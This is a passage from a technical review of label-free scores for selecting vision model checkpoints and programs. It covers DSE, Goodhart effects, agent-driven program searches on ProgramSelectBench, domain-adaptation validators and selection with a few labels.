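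Existing scores did not track the decline. Kendall's tau between score and segmentation performance within a run averaged −0.08 for RankMe and −0.30 for LiDAR across the methods and four data sets. Yet in five of the runs, RankMe's tau with nearest-neighbour classification averaged 0.79. RankMe tracked classification well but not segmentation during the same kind of training, which looks more like a mismatch between tasks than a score failing under optimization pressure.

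Their own score, the Dense representation Structure Estimator (DSE), uses the features of image patches instead of whole images:

1. Take 2,048 training images and compute the features of every patch.
2. Group the patches with k-means, using about three clusters per image.
3. Measure the average distance from a patch to the nearest centre of another cluster, M_inter.
4. Estimate the average radius of a cluster, M_intra, from the singular values of its centred features.
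5. Compute the effective rank of patches drawn from different images, M_dim.
6. Combine them as DSE = M_inter − M_intra + λM_dim. Higher is better.

K-means assigns every patch to its nearest centre, so separation would always look perfect in a patch-by-patch comparison. Step 4 therefore uses a radius for the whole cluster. The weight λ puts the two parts on the same scale, based on how much each varies across all the checkpoints, so the preferred checkpoint can depend on which others the developer saved.

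DSE's average tau was 0.57, compared with 0.39 for separation alone and 0.24 for rank alone, which is RankMe applied to patches. The two parts detect different failures. MoCo v3 got worse because its patch features collapsed onto fewer dimensions, while DINO's clusters became harder to separate. DSE still did poorly on DINO, with a tau between 0.00 and 0.42.

Selecting checkpoints with DSE gives an average gain of 3.0 points, compared with 3.6 points for selecting with labels. Much of DSE's gain comes from MoCo v3, whose overlap on one data set rose from 5.9% to 42.0%. Without MoCo v3, the average gain is about 2.0 points. Nine of the sixteen methods gained less than one point on average. Someone still has to choose among the shortlisted checkpoints.

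### Training on the dense score

Dai and colleagues also subtracted a small multiple of DSE from the training loss and trained for ten more passes, starting from the best checkpoint. This is how overlap on one segmentation data set changed when they used both parts or only one:

| Added to training | DINO | MoCo v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.6% | 49.1% |
| Rank only | 56.9% | 52.3% |
| Separation only | 57.4% | Collapsed |
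| Both parts | 57.8% | 52.1% |

Training on the full score improved both models. For DINO, the sum of the two parts ranks the four versions in the same order as segmentation performance. For MoCo v3, the only error is between two versions that differ by 0.2 points. Goodhart's law therefore doesn't mean that every score stops working as soon as people train on it.

The collapsed run shows how one half of the score, M_inter − M_intra, can go wrong. This difference was negative for every model that trained successfully, including −0.96 for ordinary MoCo v3. If every patch had the same features, all distances and radii would be zero, and so would the difference. A completely collapsed model would therefore score higher on this half than every working model, and the optimiser may have found that solution. The rank half rules it out, much as the two parts of CLID constrain each other.

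The experiment also optimized the score only weakly, with a weight of 0.001 and a short period of extra training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit would persist at a weight ten or a hundred times larger.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have raised one score in steps, kept everything else fixed, and measured accuracy on many tasks at each step. The search over VICReg's covariance weight described earlier comes closest. In that search, accuracy on car photographs peaked well before rank did. But Garrido and colleagues were not trying to measure Goodhart effects, and they ran most settings only once.

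A small study from 2026 compares different kinds of pressure instead. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained a tiny vision transformer with a contrastive loss and a task of predicting hidden patches, then changed the term that spreads the embeddings. RDMReg is similar to SIGReg but aims for a different distribution. The results are averages over five seeds:

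| Added term | Effective rank, out of 256 | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| RDMReg | 109.8 | 55.1% |
| VICReg's variance and covariance terms | 248.4 | 51.1% |

The model with the highest rank had the lowest accuracy. Very low rank did not help either. With a simpler matching loss in place of the contrastive one, SIGReg gave a rank of 9.4 and an accuracy of 49.2%. Giakoumoglou and colleagues report that weighting SIGReg more heavily in that version raised rank but lowered accuracy. They suspect that VICReg's covariance term conflicts with patch prediction, so rank itself may not explain the low accuracy. The rank figures should also be read with some caution, because the paper describes another of its models as collapsing to a low rank but lists that rank as 164.5.

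A proper test would add one score to the training objective of an otherwise fixed recipe, at perhaps six weights ranging from zero to clearly too high. It would measure performance on classification, segmentation and imbalanced data. Comparing the results with ordinary models, as described earlier, would then show whether any shortfall was a Goodhart effect. With three seeds per weight, the test would take 18 training runs, far fewer than the 110 models in the original RankMe study.

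## What happens when an automated search selects on a score?

An automated search can raise a score even when the score isn't part of the training loss, because it produces many candidates and keeps those that score highest. AI agents that write code make such searches easy to run. In AgentSSL, Lin and colleagues studied what happens when label-free scores guide these searches in *semi*-supervised learning, where a program learns from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The agents built classifiers on two existing vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, so the results are only indirect evidence about training self-supervised encoders.

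### How the agents searched

Lin and colleagues used six image tasks, each with two different numbers of labels. Each search ran for 8 or 15 hours and repeated three steps:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a complete learning program.
2. The system runs the program and computes a feedback score.
3. The language model receives the score and any error messages, then repairs the program or tries to improve the best-scoring one so far.

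At the end, the program with the highest feedback score wins, so the same number both guides the search and decides the result.

In one version, the feedback was the average of eight label-free scores, each rescaled from 0 to 1. One was RankMe, the effective rank of the features. Four others (AMI, ARI, V-measure and FMI) measure cluster agreement, which is how well clusters of images with similar features match the labels the program predicts. The silhouette score measures how tight and well separated the clusters are, BNM is high when predictions are confident and varied, and SND measures how closely the features are packed together. So cluster agreement made up half of the average, and RankMe only an eighth.

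In the other version, the system held back some of the few labelled images and gave the agents each program's accuracy on them as feedback.

Lin and colleagues released the results as a benchmark, ProgramSelectBench, with 16,977 trained programs. Searches with label-free feedback produced 7,368 of them, searches with labelled feedback produced 5,361, and the other 4,248 use methods designed by people. Each program appears three times, each time trained on different labelled images, so the agents wrote about 4,200 distinct programs.

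### What the choice cost

The agents often found good programs. In 8 of the 12 settings, their best program was more accurate than the best human-designed one, by up to 21.8 percentage points. Choosing that program was much harder. The table gives the selection regret in percentage points, with the smaller number of labels first:

| Task | Labels per class | Label-free feedback | Labelled feedback |
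|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 3, 6 | 3.8, 10.7 | 0.7, 2.3 |
| Scenes | 3, 6 | 1.9, 3.6 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Satellite images | 1, 2 | 14.4, 2.3 | –, 10.4 |
| Eye disease | 40, 80 | 24.1, 18.6 | 38.1, 47.3 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 10, 20 | 13.6, 3.2 | 0.0, 2.7 |
| Distances in driving scenes | 5, 10 | 10.5, 21.0 | 8.2, 19.8 |

Labelled feedback had the lower regret in 8 of the 11 settings where both were possible, but it also had the largest loss, 47 points. The average regret across those settings was 10.3 points with label-free feedback and 11.8 with labelled. Without the eye-disease task, the averages would be 7.8 with label-free feedback and 4.9 with labelled.

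On that task, the labelled images may have misled the agents because of their mix of classes. The labelled set has equal numbers of images from each of five disease levels, while roughly three-quarters of the eyes in the public collection behind the task are healthy. A program that called every eye healthy would be right on about 20% of the balanced images and about 74% of the full collection. The best programs found with labelled feedback reached 72.5% and 73.5%, so much of their accuracy may come from often predicting "healthy". Such programs would rank low on the balanced validation images.

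This could also help explain why Lin and colleagues found that both kinds of feedback sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy, for example on the eye-disease and driving tasks. The searches still produced good programs, probably because the language model tried many different ideas regardless of the feedback.

Noise is another problem for labelled feedback. *AIRA_2* (2026) examines research agents that measured their own progress on changing validation splits and did worse as the search went on. It attributes the decline to lucky splits, the regressional mechanism described earlier, whereas previous work had attributed it to overfitting. The evidence is that longer searches kept helping when the researchers evaluated every program in the same way on hidden data, and that selecting on data already used in the search was nearly as good as selecting on unseen data.

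The problem also arises without agents. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) proposed ranking candidates by each of seven label-free scores and choosing the one with the best average rank. When Lin and colleagues applied this rule to the human-designed programs, the regret ranged from 1.7 to 42.7 points.

### A possible Goodhart effect on CLEVR

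Of the study's tasks, CLEVR (object counting) comes closest to testing Goodhart's law. Lin and colleagues used three of the cluster-agreement scores (AMI, ARI and FMI) to choose programs from two kinds of pool. The regret in the two label settings was 0 and 3 points when the programs had been found with labelled feedback, but 15 and 39 points when they had been found with label-free feedback that included these scores. The best programs in the label-free pools averaged at most 53% accuracy, and guessing among the eight possible counts gives 12.5%, so a loss of 39 points is very large.

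A search could exploit cluster agreement. Suppose the features group the scenes by the colour of the largest object, and a program assigns a different count to each colour. The program's predictions match the clusters perfectly, so a search that rewards agreement would keep it, even though the predictions are only about as accurate as guessing.

However, the pools also differ in size and in the programs they contain, not just in feedback. The label-free searches produced larger pools, with 1,113 and 456 trained programs against 375 and 243, but by the best-of-n calculation, size alone should raise the expected regret by only about a tenth. Each pool comes from only three searches, in which later programs are revisions of earlier ones, so a single bad idea can produce many high-scoring programs.

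Two other results count against a simple Goodhart explanation. Zhang and colleagues' average rank lost 15.6 and 20.3 points among the human-designed CLEVR programs, which no search had selected for their scores, so large losses are possible on this task without such a search. If optimisation had made the feedback unreliable, the eight-score average should have been affected most, because the agents were trying to raise it. Yet with 20 labels per class its regret was only 3.2 points, although that figure comes from choosing within one search at a time and isn't directly comparable with the 15 and 39 points.

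The benchmark could support the test described earlier for distinguishing a weak score from a Goodhart effect. The human-designed programs would be the ordinary models, and programs from successive stages of the label-free searches would be the selected models.

### Programs that share features

A more basic limitation is that a score computed only from a representation can't distinguish between programs that use the same representation. If two programs use the same frozen DINOv2 features, they have the same RankMe score on the same images, even if one is 70% accurate and the other performs at chance. Lin and colleagues point out that agents may well produce such programs, since they can change how a classifier uses the features without changing the features.

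The best eye-disease program, for example, trains nothing. It compares each image's frozen DINOv2 features with those of similar images and with an average for each class, and it accounts for the natural order of the disease levels. Other programs could use the same features badly and have the same RankMe score.

Cluster agreement and BNM can distinguish between programs with the same features because both scores also use the predictions. RankMe adds the same amount to each of these programs' eight-score average, so it can't help choose among them. It can still add more to programs built on one vision model than to those built on another, whatever their accuracy.

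### Earlier evidence from domain adaptation

Researchers in domain adaptation had already faced this selection problem. They train a model on labelled images of one kind, such as product photographs, and adapt it to unlabelled images of another kind, such as drawings. They use scores called validators to choose a checkpoint without labels for the new images.

*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* compares eight validators on a million checkpoints from ten training methods. Even with the best validator for each method, average accuracy was 1.7 to 6.3 points below the oracle's. Some of the chosen models were less accurate than the unadapted model. On one task, the checkpoints with the highest silhouette scores were the least accurate, although Spearman's rho over all the checkpoints was 0.585. SND, one of the eight scores that later guided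 the agents, was consistently the weakest validator.

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested 15 validators, including RankMe. The correlations with accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65 when the original images were available during adaptation, and the best validator changed with the setting. The table gives the average accuracy of the models chosen by RankMe and by V-measure, one of the cluster-agreement scores:

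| Adaptation setting | No adaptation | RankMe | V-measure | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and new images available | 63.5% | 60.9% | 66.3% | 69.9% |
| Only new images available | 56.5% | 59.4% | 61.3% | 64.9% |
| One batch at a time, corrupted images | 70.6% | 81.2% | 60.9% | 85.5% |
| One batch at a time, Office-Home | 57.0% | 31.5% | 32.5% | 58.7% |

On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects shown in photographs, clip art and other styles, choosing by either score gave far worse results than leaving the model alone, even though the unadapted model was among the candidates. RankMe was the best validator on the corrupted images, where choosing by V-measure was worse than no adaptation. In the second row, RankMe's correlation with accuracy was −0.02, yet choosing by it still improved on the unadapted model by 2.9 points.

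These results also allow a rough check for Goodhart effects, because some adaptation methods optimise a quantity that is also used as a validator. If optimising a score weakens it, the score's regret should be larger for the method that optimises it than for other methods. The figures below are calculated from Ericsson and colleagues' accuracies. MMD measures the distance between the features of the two kinds of image, and InfoMax is high when each prediction is confident and the predictions as a whole are varied.

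| Validator | Method that trains towards it | Regret for that method | Average regret for other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNM | BNM | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| MMD | MMD | 20.8 | 17.8 |
| InfoMax (only new images available) | SHOT | 9.5 | 6.8 |

The differences are small and don't all have the same sign. The methods also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence either way.

Entropy measures how uncertain a model's predictions are, and a method called TENT adapts a model by lowering it. When Ericsson and colleagues chose the TENT model with the lowest entropy on Office-Home, its accuracy was 2.4%, probably because a model can have very low entropy by confidently putting every image in the same class. But on the corrupted images, adapting with TENT and selecting by entropy gave an accuracy of 83.2%, close to the oracle's 84.8%.

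Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) found similar losses on medical images. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?* evaluated over 80,000 checkpoints with 13 validators on brain scans, chest X-rays and eye images, covering 11 cases such as moving a model from one hospital's scans to another's. Even the best validator for each case had an average regret of 6.4 points, and a hospital could not know in advance which validator that would be.

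Xiong and colleagues also found that validators were much worse at ranking checkpoints from different training methods. In one case, a validator's correlation with accuracy was 0.57 among checkpoints from one method and −0.04 when all the methods were pooled. Some of that drop may come from including only the ten highest-scoring checkpoints from each method in the pool, which tends to lower a correlation by itself, as in the earlier best-of-n example.

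### Spending a few labels on the choice

*Tune it the Right Way* (2021), which introduced SND, suggests that labeling a small set of the new images may be reasonable when label-free validation is difficult. The simplest approach is to label a few randomly chosen images and keep the model that gets the most right. Active selection tries to use fewer labels by choosing which images to label.

*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) introduces an active method called CODA. It combines all the models' predictions into a provisional label for each image, and uses these labels to estimate how often each model confuses one class with another. It then requests the true label that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, updates its estimates and repeats. On more than half of 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels to find a model within one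 percentage point of the best.

Lin and colleagues tried random labelling, CODA and three other methods on their benchmark, with at most 25 labels for each choice. All five generally had much lower regret than the label-free scores. Random labelling had the lowest average regret on the human-designed programs. On the eye-disease task, 25 random labels may also help by reflecting the real mix of classes.

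Twenty-five labels are enough because the programs often differ in accuracy by much more than the measurement error. With 25 labels, the measured accuracy of a program that is right half the time has a standard error of 10 points. If the programs' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points, the earlier formula for noisy measurements gives an expected correlation of 0.83 between measured and true accuracy. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the correlation is only 0.20. A few random labels can therefore rule out bad programs but are a poor way to choose among several good ones.

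Labels used for selection are not available for training. To measure this cost, Lin and colleagues compared two ways of using the same number of labels. One used all of them for training and chose a program by label-free scores, and the other used half for training and half for selection. The table shows how much the second approach changed final accuracy, in percentage points:

| Task | Random labelling | CODA | ModelSelector |
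|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | −4.7 | −2.5 | −2.3 |
| Scenes | −0.8 | −2.1 | −0.9 |
| Satellite images | −3.5 | −0.9 | −13.2 |
| Eye disease | +26.1 | +21.2 | +18.7 |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | −5.8 | −29.1 | −2.1 |
| Distances in driving scenes | +10.0 | +14.6 | 0.0 |

With all five selection methods, moving labels to selection helped most on the eye-disease task and lowered accuracy on four of the other five tasks. Random labelling gained 3.6 points on average over the six tasks, but lost about 1 point on average over the five other than eye disease. A developer would need to know how badly the label-free scores were doing to decide whether moving labels to selection was worthwhile.

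CODA's 29-point loss on CLEVR may come from its reliance on consensus. Programs from the same search often share code and could share mistakes, which would make the provisional labels wrong. More labels don't always improve the choice. On the eye-disease task with 40 training labels per class, CODA and ModelSelector both found the best program with fewer than 25 labels, then switched after 40 labels to one that was 30 points worse. The results of random labelling depend on which images happen to be labelled, and its regret had a standard deviation of 3.8 points between repeats, compared with 1.7 for ModelSelector.

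Xiong and colleagues' results are less favourable to small numbers of labels. They labelled 5 to 25 brain scans, or 1% to 5% of the images in the other cases, and kept the most accurate checkpoint. With the most labels, average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.2% for the best validator in each case and 84.5% for the oracle. But even 1% of a large X-ray collection can be more than 260 images. On the brain scans alone, 25 labels gave an average of 84.6%, slightly below the best validator's 85.2%. The 84.6% is probably slightly too high, because the 25 scans used to choose a checkpoint were also among the roughly 100 used to measure its accuracy. Averaging the predictions of checkpoints chosen by all the validators gave 87.6% on the brain scans, without using any labels for the new scans.
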